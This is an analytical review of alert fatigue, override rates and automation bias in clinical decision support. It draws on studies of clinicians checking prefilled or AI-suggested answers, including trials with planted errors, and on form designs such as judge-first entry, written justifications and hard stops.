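Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians pay less attention to alerts after seeing too many, especially irrelevant ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* defines it partly by high override rates and a shift from deliberate to habitual thinking. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* argues that an override is not a direct sign of fatigue, since clinicians may be dismissing a duplicate message or making a justified exception. The second view fits the evidence better, because if only 7% of alerts are relevant, even a perfectly attentive doctor will have a very high override rate.

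Overriding alerts at the same rate whatever the danger would be a stronger sign of habit. In Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening allergic reactions and 98.9% of the others. Physicians there told Masud and colleagues that they often see the alerts coming and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. But the alerts were also poor. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug listed as an allergy, and in 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before. The figures don't show whether prescribers were ignoring the alerts out of habit or correctly judging that most did not apply.

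There is some evidence that the number of alerts affects how clinicians respond to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and did not follow them over time. Busier wards could also explain the result, since they may both produce more alerts and tire nurses more.

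A clinician who responds to an alert quickly may still have taken it into account. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* reports that clinicians took a median of 7 seconds to acknowledge an alert about sinus infections, yet the share of patients receiving the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Seven seconds may be enough to read a short reminder about a familiar choice, though not to find a scan and measure a tumour.

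Hospitals still have reasons to add alerts. People involved in approving alerts told Khan and Schnipper that colleagues preferred too many alerts to too few, partly for fear that a clinician would miss something. The committee that approves an alert can point to it as a safety measure, but clinicians have to attend to it. The interviewees were volunteers from one hospital, and most people the researchers contacted did not reply, so clinicians with the strongest complaints may be overrepresented.

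### When doctors override advice on CT for pulmonary embolism

Scan results help assess overrides without relying entirely on a reviewer's opinion. Researchers at an American academic hospital examined 2,993 CT scans that emergency physicians ordered for suspected pulmonary embolism between January 2011 and August 2013. The software advised a D-dimer blood test before a CT scan for patients with a Wells score of 4 or less.

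The physicians went against this advice for 589 scans. In 563 they scanned a low-scoring patient without the blood test, and in the other 26 they scanned a patient whose blood test was normal. They found an embolism in 25 of the 589 scans (4.2%), compared with 270 of the 2,404 scans that followed the advice (11.2%). None of the 26 patients with a normal blood test had an embolism. After adjustment for risk factors, the odds of finding an embolism were 51.3% lower when physicians overrode the advice.

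The group in which clinicians followed the advice included patients with high Wells scores, which explains part of the raw gap. But the researchers found a similar result when they compared only patients unlikely to have an embolism. So on average, clinicians were not overriding the advice for patients whose risk the score had underestimated.

Many of the 25 patients with embolisms in the override group would probably have had an abnormal D-dimer result and been scanned anyway, so overriding probably prevented fewer than 25 missed diagnoses. The study included only patients who had a scan, so it did not measure how many embolisms physicians missed when they followed the advice and did not scan.

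Two later studies found smaller relative differences. AuntMinnie's *Clinical decision support boosts PE diagnostic yield on CTPA* describes a study of inpatients at Massachusetts General Hospital. *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems* used the records of 1,566 emergency patients to determine afterwards whether doctors had followed the steps of several scores, including the Wells score.

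| Patients | Embolism found when doctors followed the advice or score | Embolism found when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients, 2011–2013 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Hospital inpatients | 18.3% | 14.2% |
| Emergency patients, 2018–2019, Wells score | 19% | 11% |

In the inpatient study, which covered 340,146 admissions, use of the scan fell by 7.4% after the hospital introduced the software, but the overall share of scans that found an embolism did not change. Among emergency patients in the study in the table's last row, 15% of the scans that doctors apparently ordered on a hunch, with no score or D-dimer test in the record, found an embolism. Doctors' unaided judgement was therefore better, at least in that hospital, than one might conclude from the first study.

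### A low override rate can hide careless confirmation

The Wells score depends partly on the doctor's own judgement of whether an embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis. In the earlier example, the patient's only other finding is a fast pulse. If the doctor answers no, the software advises a blood test, and it logs an override if the doctor orders the scan anyway. If the doctor answers yes, no alert appears, and the software logs the same scan as compliance.

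An override rejects the software's advice, whereas an attestation gives the software the answer it needs to continue. A clinician in a hurry may use either to get past the screen. If overriding requires a typed reason and attesting takes one click, some clinicians will attest to avoid typing, and the override rate will fall without any improvement in care.

A low override rate can be misleading, as the lung radiotherapy rule shows. Suppose two hospitals each consider radiotherapy for 100 patients whose tumours are too close to the airways. The first hospital records the distances, so its engine warns about all 100 patients, and doctors override 60 of the warnings. The second has no distances on record and asks doctors to attest that each tumour is far enough away. They wrongly attest to this for 98 of the patients, so the engine finds the criterion met and gives no warning. The first hospital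 has an override rate of 60% and the second has no overrides, but the second treats 38 more unsuitable patients.

Real systems also let clinicians clear an alert by agreeing with it. A doctor can resolve a MedGuard alert by adding a suggested diagnosis to the chart, which amounts to confirming that the patient has the condition. Eye doctors accepted suggestions on 97% of flagged prescriptions. The suggestions may have been very good, since eye drugs tend to have clear uses, but the study did not report checking the added diagnoses against the patients' conditions. In Samal and colleagues' study, a hard stop required doctors to accept, defer or override the alert, and four medication orders appear to have gone through by mistake. One patient noticed a blood pressure drug on her list that she had never taken.

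A better measure of careful confirmation is how often clinicians answer yes in cases known not to qualify, which is *f* in the earlier formula for the value of a yes. Its counterpart for alerts is *m*, the share of relevant alerts that clinicians override. Both measure how often a clinician proceeds when the correct response is to stop, and neither can be calculated from the log alone.

For the lung rule, a hospital could take scans that a specialist has measured independently and look only at the tumours that were too close. If clinicians had said yes to 20 of 100 such tumours, *f* would be about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 29%. Even if clinicians had said yes to none of 30, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, because the sample is small. The hospital would also need to check the patients who do qualify, because a clinician who answered no every time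 would have an *f* of zero.

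## Automation bias when the software proposes an answer

A clinician who finds the distance box empty has to measure the gap on the scan, but one who finds "2.6 cm" already entered decides whether the number needs checking and, if so, looks for a reason to reject it. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) also treats verifying advice as a different task from producing an answer from scratch.

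A prefilled answer can also influence what the doctor checks. For example, the software might enter "2.6 cm from the right main bronchus" when the tumour lies 1.3 cm from the bronchus to the lower lobe. A doctor who opens the scan and measures from the right main bronchus will get 2.6 cm and keep the answer. The criterion covers every listed airway, but she has checked only the one the software named. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a proposed diagnosis may lead doctors to look for features that fit it.

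Finding errors is also hard in itself. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information written by the language model GPT-4o. They detected only 15.8% of its false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. A distance is easier to check than a page of text because it is a single claim that the clinician can compare with the scan, but the clinician still has to open the scan.

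### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission (following wrong advice) and of omission (missing what the software did not flag). A prefilled answer such as "more than 2 cm from the airway: yes" can lead to both.

A clinician who leaves the "yes" in place when the real gap is 1.4 cm makes a commission error. Accepting a wrong "no" is also a commission error, and it may be harder to discover because the patient is never treated and so never has a complication that would prompt someone to recheck the scan. On the Da Vinci form, a prefilled answer stands unless somebody changes it, so a clinician can make either error without clicking anything.

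An omission error can occur even when the software's answer is correct. For example, a patient may have two tumours, but the software measures only the larger one, which is 3.1 cm from the nearest airway. The screen shows nothing about the smaller one, which touches a bronchus. A wrong "yes" can also lead to an omission, because the engine then treats the criterion as met and gives no warning. The clinician may take the lack of a warning as a second reason to think all is well.

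Most experiments test errors of commission, since a wrong suggestion is easy to plant. Some older evidence covers errors of omission. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which wrong prompts from cancer detection software made readers miss cancers that they had read correctly without the software.

### The trial of 44 AI-trained physicians

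*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written case descriptions.

Half of the physicians could see ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations for all six cases, and the other half could see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of them. According to the registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and they could also use conventional references.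 NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

Three physicians who did not know the groups scored the answers:

| | Correct advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (95% CI 10.0 to 26.6) |

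The reasoning score depends heavily on the top diagnosis. Another copy of the registry entry (Syfrah, 2025) lists 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis but at most 3 for proposing suitable next steps. A separate registration of the same trial, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), gives only 2 points for the top diagnosis. The second row of the table shows a similar effect and does not depend on how many points the top diagnosis receives.

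These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half the cases in the second group had correct advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap in correct top diagnoses was about 29 points in those cases, and physicians given wrong advice still named the right diagnosis about 62% of the time. If the 30% who did not consult ChatGPT were also unaffected, those who did consult it were right about 49% of the time.

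The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training did not remove automation bias. Ashoo concludes from it that the training made no difference, but the trial cannot show this because everyone in both groups was trained.

### Whether the effect is specific to machines

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to machines. Physicians who read the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might have been misled just as often. The trial cannot rule this out, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT.

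It also had no group without advice, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the help from correct advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 80%, for example, correct advice added about 5 points and the partly wrong advice took away about 7.

Separating these effects would take three more groups. One would get no advice. The other two would get the same correct and partly wrong texts as in the trial, but labelled as a colleague's opinion. Let *C* be the average score with correct advice and *W* the score with wrong advice. The part of the effect that is specific to machines is then

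(*C*<sub>AI</sub> − *W*<sub>AI</sub>) − (*C*<sub>colleague</sub> − *W*<sub>colleague</sub>).

The trial measured only the first bracket. If the second is just as large, the objection is correct.

Gaube and colleagues had already measured both brackets in a different task. They showed eight chest X-rays, each with a proposed diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received six accurate diagnoses and two wrong ones.

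Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors 38% better. Labelling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, yet they followed it about as often. 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. This study had no unaided group either, so it can't show how many of them would have been wrong without advice.

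Studies can measure how advice changes people's answers by recording an unaided answer first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's assessment. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the fall was 9.6 points.

The effect of labeling advice as coming from AI may also vary. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found higher accuracy when participants believed the advice came from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference* cites other research in which people were less forgiving of machine errors than of human ones.

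The objection is therefore probably right that much of the 14-point difference has nothing to do with machines. But people show automation bias when they check the software's answer too little, even if they trust machines no more than colleagues. So a distance copied from a radiologist's old report may mislead a hospital clinician as much as one that a model estimated. The software can also repeat its mistake across thousands of records, while a colleague's mistake in a referral letter is limited to that letter.

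### Whether it matters who answers first

In the lung example, the form could show the software's figure at once or only after the clinician has entered a measurement. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. The research appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. The preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gives more detail and reports more mixed results.

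The experiment involved 153 primary care doctors, who each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two orders:

- **human first**: the doctor made a diagnosis, saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise the answer;
- **AI first**: the doctor made a diagnosis with the suggestion on screen, then reconsidered it with the suggestion hidden.

Xu and colleagues assigned each doctor one of four displays. One showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and the others added a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. They called doctors "deferential" if they were correct only on images where the AI was also correct.

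Showing the AI first raised the share of deferential doctors in most comparisons. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, was for written explanations. The 153 doctors were divided among eight combinations, about 19 in each, so this increase amounts to three or four people. A similar experiment with 623 members of the public found an average increase of 8.4 points, which could be due to chance. Showing the AI first did not significantly change final accuracy in either group.

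The measure of deference is also crude. Without help, the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct for only 11.5% of images. At that rate, a doctor who ignored the AI would still have about a 78% chance (0.885²) of missing both of two images that the AI got wrong, and would then count as deferential. This inflates the number of doctors who appear to defer, but it affects both orders equally, so it does not explain the difference between them. The low unaided accuracy also weakens the paper's finding that doctors resisted wrong suggestions, because their accuracy, which hardly fell when the AI was wrong, had very little room to fall.

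The order may still matter more for the lung rule than for overall accuracy in this experiment. If seeing the AI's answer first makes doctors follow it more, their accuracy rises when the AI is right and falls when it is wrong, and the two effects can cancel out. A confirmation step exists to catch the AI's wrong answers, so missing more of them is serious even if average accuracy stays the same.

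### How a suggestion can shift a measurement

A clinician can also be influenced by a number without accepting it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments, a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct one.

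Many experts moved only part of the way towards the AI's figure, which is known as anchoring. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final answer, the weight given to the advice is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. Its influence increased when the experts had limited time.

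Near a cut-off, a partial shift can change the result. Suppose the cut-off is 2 cm and a doctor would measure 1.8 cm on her own, but the software proposes 2.6 cm. If she gives the proposal a weight of 0.5, she records 2.2 cm and the tumour passes. Any weight above 0.25 would put her answer above 2 cm, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. The form would log her answer as a correction, although the software had influenced it.

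A doctor measuring with a digital ruler has less freedom than a pathologist judging a percentage by eye, but she still has to choose the edges. The earlier example of a 2 mm strand at the tumour's edge shows that defensible choices can together change the measurement by several millimetres. A proposed figure could influence those choices without her noticing.

### Experienced readers of scans

Two imaging studies compared readers with different levels of experience. In the first, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

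In the second study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial software that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Half of the scans contained a false mark. The table shows how often the radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots.

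| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly with a right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly with a wrong suggestion | Certain of no aneurysm, without software | Certain of no aneurysm, with a false mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped readers in both studies, but fully protected them only in the second, where each row represents just three people. Even the most experienced mammogram readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They had to choose between neighbouring categories, which is more like judging a gap near the 2 cm limit than deciding whether a bulge exists.

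Readers in the aneurysm study showed little concern about what the software might miss, because they assumed its makers had designed it to catch nearly everything. This attitude could lead to omission errors, but the researchers measured only how readers responded to false marks.

Some doctors may follow a suggestion they don't believe. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a study of chest X-rays, found that wrong AI results influenced radiologists less when they believed the results would be deleted rather than kept in the patient's file. More skill in reading scans would not help a doctor who accepts a suggestion in order to protect herself.

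A doctor who gets the finding right can also still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainees in breast imaging. Even when they had categorised the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases. This is another reason to ask the clinician for the distance and let the engine compare it with the limit.

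### When results contradict the software

Clinicians might learn from experience that a prefilled field is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this kind of learning in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

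The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
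|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' treatment decisions made the labels in the first experiment look accurate. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because physicians withheld an effective drug from more of the others. A physician could discover the error only by comparing recovery rates among the treated patients in each group.

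Some trust in the labels was reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that their results cannot fully distinguish bias from sensible deference. They had found the same pattern among the public with labels that they did not explicitly attribute to AI. This fits the objection to the trial in Pakistan. But sensible deference does not easily explain why physicians in the second experiment rated a useless drug as moderately effective after seeing how 60 patients fared.

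Feedback in a lung clinic is much slower and less clear. In the Indiana trial, 54% of patients with central tumours were still free of severe side effects after two years. A doctor who accepted wrong distances would therefore see many of those patients do well, and might never connect the others' complications with a wrong distance on a form.

### From test cases to routine confirmation

These results probably hold in the same direction when clinicians confirm one criterion in routine work, but the size of the effect may differ. Checking a distance is a narrower task than making a diagnosis, and the clinician can often do it directly from the scan. The clinician may also have seen the scan before the form appeared and already formed an opinion. Researchers also choose plausible errors to plant, whereas some real errors, such as a distance of 26 cm, are obvious.

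Other differences could make checking worse in routine practice than in these experiments. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and knew that researchers would score their answers. They could also choose not to consult ChatGPT, whereas a clinician cannot avoid seeing a number already in the box. The proposed answers were often wrong in the experiments, for 12 of 40 mammograms and 3 of 6 written cases, and clinicians have less reason to check when errors are rarer.

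Computer readings of heart tracings are a closer parallel, because the clinician can check the tracing. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of tracings that the computer wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. Having the evidence at hand therefore helps, but doesn't guarantee that the clinician will use it.

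A recent trial in real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not, and found no sign that doctors were adopting the chatbot's text. However, the trial did not include planted errors, so it does not show how the doctors would have handled a wrong assessment.

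The harm to patients depends on how often the software is wrong and how often clinicians notice. The table shows how many wrong answers would remain among 10,000 prefilled ones. The 75% column matches the heart tracings, and the 45% column roughly matches the most experienced mammogram readers. The 20% figure is invented to represent a clinician who rarely checks.

| Prefilled answers that are wrong | Clinicians catch 75% | Clinicians catch 45% | Clinicians catch 20% |
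|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 750 | 1,650 | 2,400 |
| 5% | 125 | 275 | 400 |
| 1% | 25 | 55 | 80 |

Clinicians make mistakes with an empty box too. If 2% of their own measurements put the tumour on the wrong side of the limit, they would give 200 wrong answers in 10,000 empty boxes. If software with a 1% error rate prefilled those boxes, only 80 wrong answers would remain even if clinicians caught just a fifth of its errors. With a 5% error rate, prefilling would be better than empty boxes only if clinicians caught more than 60% of the errors.

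However, an average error rate can hide a dangerous pattern. If the software copies distances from old reports, it will be right for most stable tumours and wrong for many that have grown towards an airway. The errors would be concentrated in the patients for whom the 2 cm limit matters most, and a clinician who had come to trust the software on stable tumours would be less likely to check the distance for these patients.

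## Designs meant to make clinicians check before they confirm

A hospital can change its forms so that doctors are more likely to measure the gap themselves than to trust a prefilled distance. Researchers have studied several such changes, but mostly in diagnosis and prescribing rather than in attestation:

| Remedy | What researchers studied it on |
|---|---|
| Judging before the software's answer appears | Diagnosis |
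| Accuracy reminders and confidence colours | Diagnosis |
| A written reason, visible in the record | Prescribing alerts |
| A near hard stop | A prescribing alert that doctors could pass by certifying a need |
| Guideline text beside the question | Attestation, for one antibiotic |
| A measured value instead of a tick | Ventilator orders (trial protocol) |
| Fewer prompts | Prescribing alerts |
| A second reader | Diagnosis and medication checks |
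| Cases with known answers | Surgical checklists and radiotherapy plans |

### Measuring before the software's answer appears

On a judge-first form, the distance box starts empty. The doctor measures the gap and enters 1.8 cm. The software shows its own figure of 2.6 cm only after she has entered hers, so it cannot influence her while she is measuring. She can then revise her figure.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this order with 48 people, who classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw an AI's classification before answering. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's classification and could change their answer. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its answers so that its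 accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten sounds to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, the picture of each heart sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue to the malfunction. The paper calls the participants physicians, though 37.5% were final-year medical students.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The judge-first group did no better overall, and in the last block it scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the AI first. That gap is about one sound per person, and its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard deviations, is roughly −2 to 27 points, so judging first may not have done harm. The researchers had predicted a benefit, but there is no sign of one.

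The AI was wrong about every sound in the last block, and the judge-first group accepted about 48% of its answers. Their first answers were still about as accurate as before, so some of them had the right answer and gave it up. Their confidence in their own answers had dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Only 12.5% of all participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes.

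A doctor using a digital ruler may be less easily swayed by the software than one listening for a murmur, because she can measure again. Real software also rarely goes from 90% to 0% in 30 cases. Still, the trial suggests that having the doctor judge first may not be enough on its own, since she may still defer to the software once she sees its answer.

Other studies differ on whether the order of diagnosis and advice matters. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports that physicians were most accurate, and better at telling right advice from wrong, when the advice came after their own diagnosis. The physicians were thinking aloud as they worked, which may have made them engage more with the AI's reasoning than they would in a clinic.

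In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% before any help. The 3-point gap in overall scores could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it usually helped. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about how well either order helps doctors catch them.

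*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* gives a rough idea of how clinicians handle a disagreement with an AI after committing to an answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments of ear images. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, including 16 where it was wrong. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33, so the AI must have been wrong in those 33. The clinicians therefore accepted at most 16 of 49 wrong AI answers, or about a third. This excludes cases where the clinician and the AI made the same mistake at the start, because no disagreement would have appeared on screen.

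Judging first has drawbacks too. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who answered before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, but near the 2 cm limit a second reading is useful in such cases.

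Extra time seems to be a smaller problem. Fogliato and colleagues found no increase, and Everett and colleagues found an average increase of 57 seconds per case, which could be due to chance. For the lung rule, the doctor would spend most of any extra time measuring the gap, which is what the hospital wants.

Because judging first can lower agreement with correct suggestions, its value depends on how often the software is wrong. Let *e* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *G* the gain in accuracy on those, and *L* the loss in accuracy on correct ones. The overall change in accuracy is

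*eG* − (1 − *e*)*L*.

A design that improves accuracy by 10 points on wrong suggestions and lowers it by 2 points on correct ones helps overall only if more than about 17% of suggestions are wrong. This threshold counts every error equally. A hospital that is more concerned about treating central tumours than about turning patients away would accept the design at a lower error rate. For a distance, the loss on correct suggestions, *L*, is probably also small, because a doctor who enters 2.9 cm where the software had a correct 3.0 cm has not changed the result.

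### Accuracy reminders and confidence colours

An accuracy reminder shows the clinician how often the software has been wrong. A confidence colour shows the software's confidence level for a single answer. For example, "2.6 cm" might appear in green if the software copied it from yesterday's report, and in amber if it estimated the figure from an older scan. The reminder should make clinicians check more overall, and the colour should direct them to the answers that most need checking.

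FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions* describes a randomised trial, sponsored by Lahore University of Management Sciences, of a nudge with two mechanisms. About 50 doctors, each with at least ten hours of training in language models, were to review six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contain errors. Both groups see the recommendations, but only one also sees the nudge. This tests a remedy directly, whereas the 2025 trial in Pakistan compared correct advice with partly wrong advice.

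An average over all six cases would overstate the benefit of almost any nudge that makes doctors more sceptical, because half of the recommendations are wrong. With the same invented gain of 10 points on wrong recommendations and loss of 2 on correct ones, average accuracy would rise by 4 points in such a trial but fall by 1.4 points in a clinic where 5% of recommendations are wrong. A hospital therefore needs to know the separate effects on wrong and correct recommendations, rather than the average.

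An out-of-date reminder can also do harm. In the heart-sound trial, participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest this figure led them to overestimate the AI and doubt themselves. A reminder based on the last hundred distances someone checked would be safer than one from the manufacturer's validation study, but the hospital would have to keep checking distances to produce it.

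Colours have a different weakness, because green discourages checking. Suppose software prefills 1,000 distances, of which 50 are wrong. It marks 100 answers amber, including 30 of the wrong ones, and the rest green. A clinician who carefully checks every amber answer and no green one leaves 20 errors. Without colours, a clinician who caught 45% of errors, the rate for the most experienced mammogram readers, would leave 27 or 28. But if the software marked only 20 of the wrong answers amber, the clinician using colours would leave 30 errors, more than the one without them.

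### A written reason that colleagues can read

A clinician can tick a box with little effort and without giving a reason. Having to write a reason takes more effort, and a clinician may hesitate to write a poor one if colleagues will see it.

The best-known test of this, called accountable justification, concerned antibiotics for coughs, colds and other acute respiratory infections. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a pilot trial, describes an alert that appeared when a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for one of the listed diagnoses. The alert summarised the guideline and prompted the clinician to type a reason, which would go into the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would instead show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Clinicians who cancelled the antibiotic did not have to give a reason.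 The alert did not appear for patients with conditions such as heart failure, to whom the guideline did not apply.

The clinician can therefore go ahead without answering, but doing so leaves a visible trace. According to *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, which sets out the plan for the main trial, the prompt also signals that prescribing goes against what an authority recommends.

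The pilot found no effect, but it was too small to rule one out. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports the pilot's odds ratio as 0.98 (95% CI 0.42 to 2.29). In the main trial, published in 2016, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with the prompt than without it (95% CI 2.9 to 9.1).

The effect did not last once the prompts stopped. The trial had also tested suggesting other treatments and sending clinicians a comparison of their own prescribing with that of the best performers. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that a year after the 18 months of prompts and emails ended, only the clinicians who had received comparisons were still doing better than the control group. Northwestern Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic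 Overuse* (2017) reports one suggested explanation, that the comparisons had made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves, while the justifications depended on the prompt. Jeffrey Linder, one of the researchers, said clinics might keep the interventions permanently. That would suit an attestation form, which stays in use anyway.

Later evidence broadly favours accountability. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials in children, found more consistent effects from accountability and feedback than from digital tools alone. Researchers have also tried the prompt with opioids. In *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, clinicians had to type a reason for prescribing an opioid for acute pain, but the committees that govern the record software asked the researchers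 not to state in the record when a clinician gave none. Hospitals may therefore be unwilling to record missing reasons, which is the design's consequence for leaving the box empty.

None of this shows that the reasons clinicians gave were true. The antibiotic trials measured prescriptions, and a clinician could avoid the alert by recording a diagnosis that was not on the list. Some probably would, judging by the infection programme at the University of Virginia, where diagnoses of infection rose after doctors had to document one. Free text can also be meaningless. Doctors in Riyadh typed "CCCC" to dismiss alerts, although they had no particular reason to expect a colleague to read it.

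### Blocking the order

A hard stop makes it impossible to ignore the question. Penn Medicine describes a randomised trial, published in 2010, in which Brian Strom and colleagues tested a slightly weaker design. The blood thinner warfarin can cause bleeding when patients take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Their "nearly hard stop" blocked an order for both drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed the combination. For clinicians in the control group, a pharmacist intervened as usual.

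Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, and their orders triggered 342 alerts:

| | Near hard stop | Usual procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

This is a very large effect for a change to a screen. However, the hospital's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had received one of the drugs late. According to Penn Medicine, none of them came to harm. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 near-hard-stop alerts would have ended with the desired response, instead of 111. The block prevented about 85 more orders and caused four known delays. Some of the 85 patients may also have needed both drugs, since the trial counted any abandoned order as a success.

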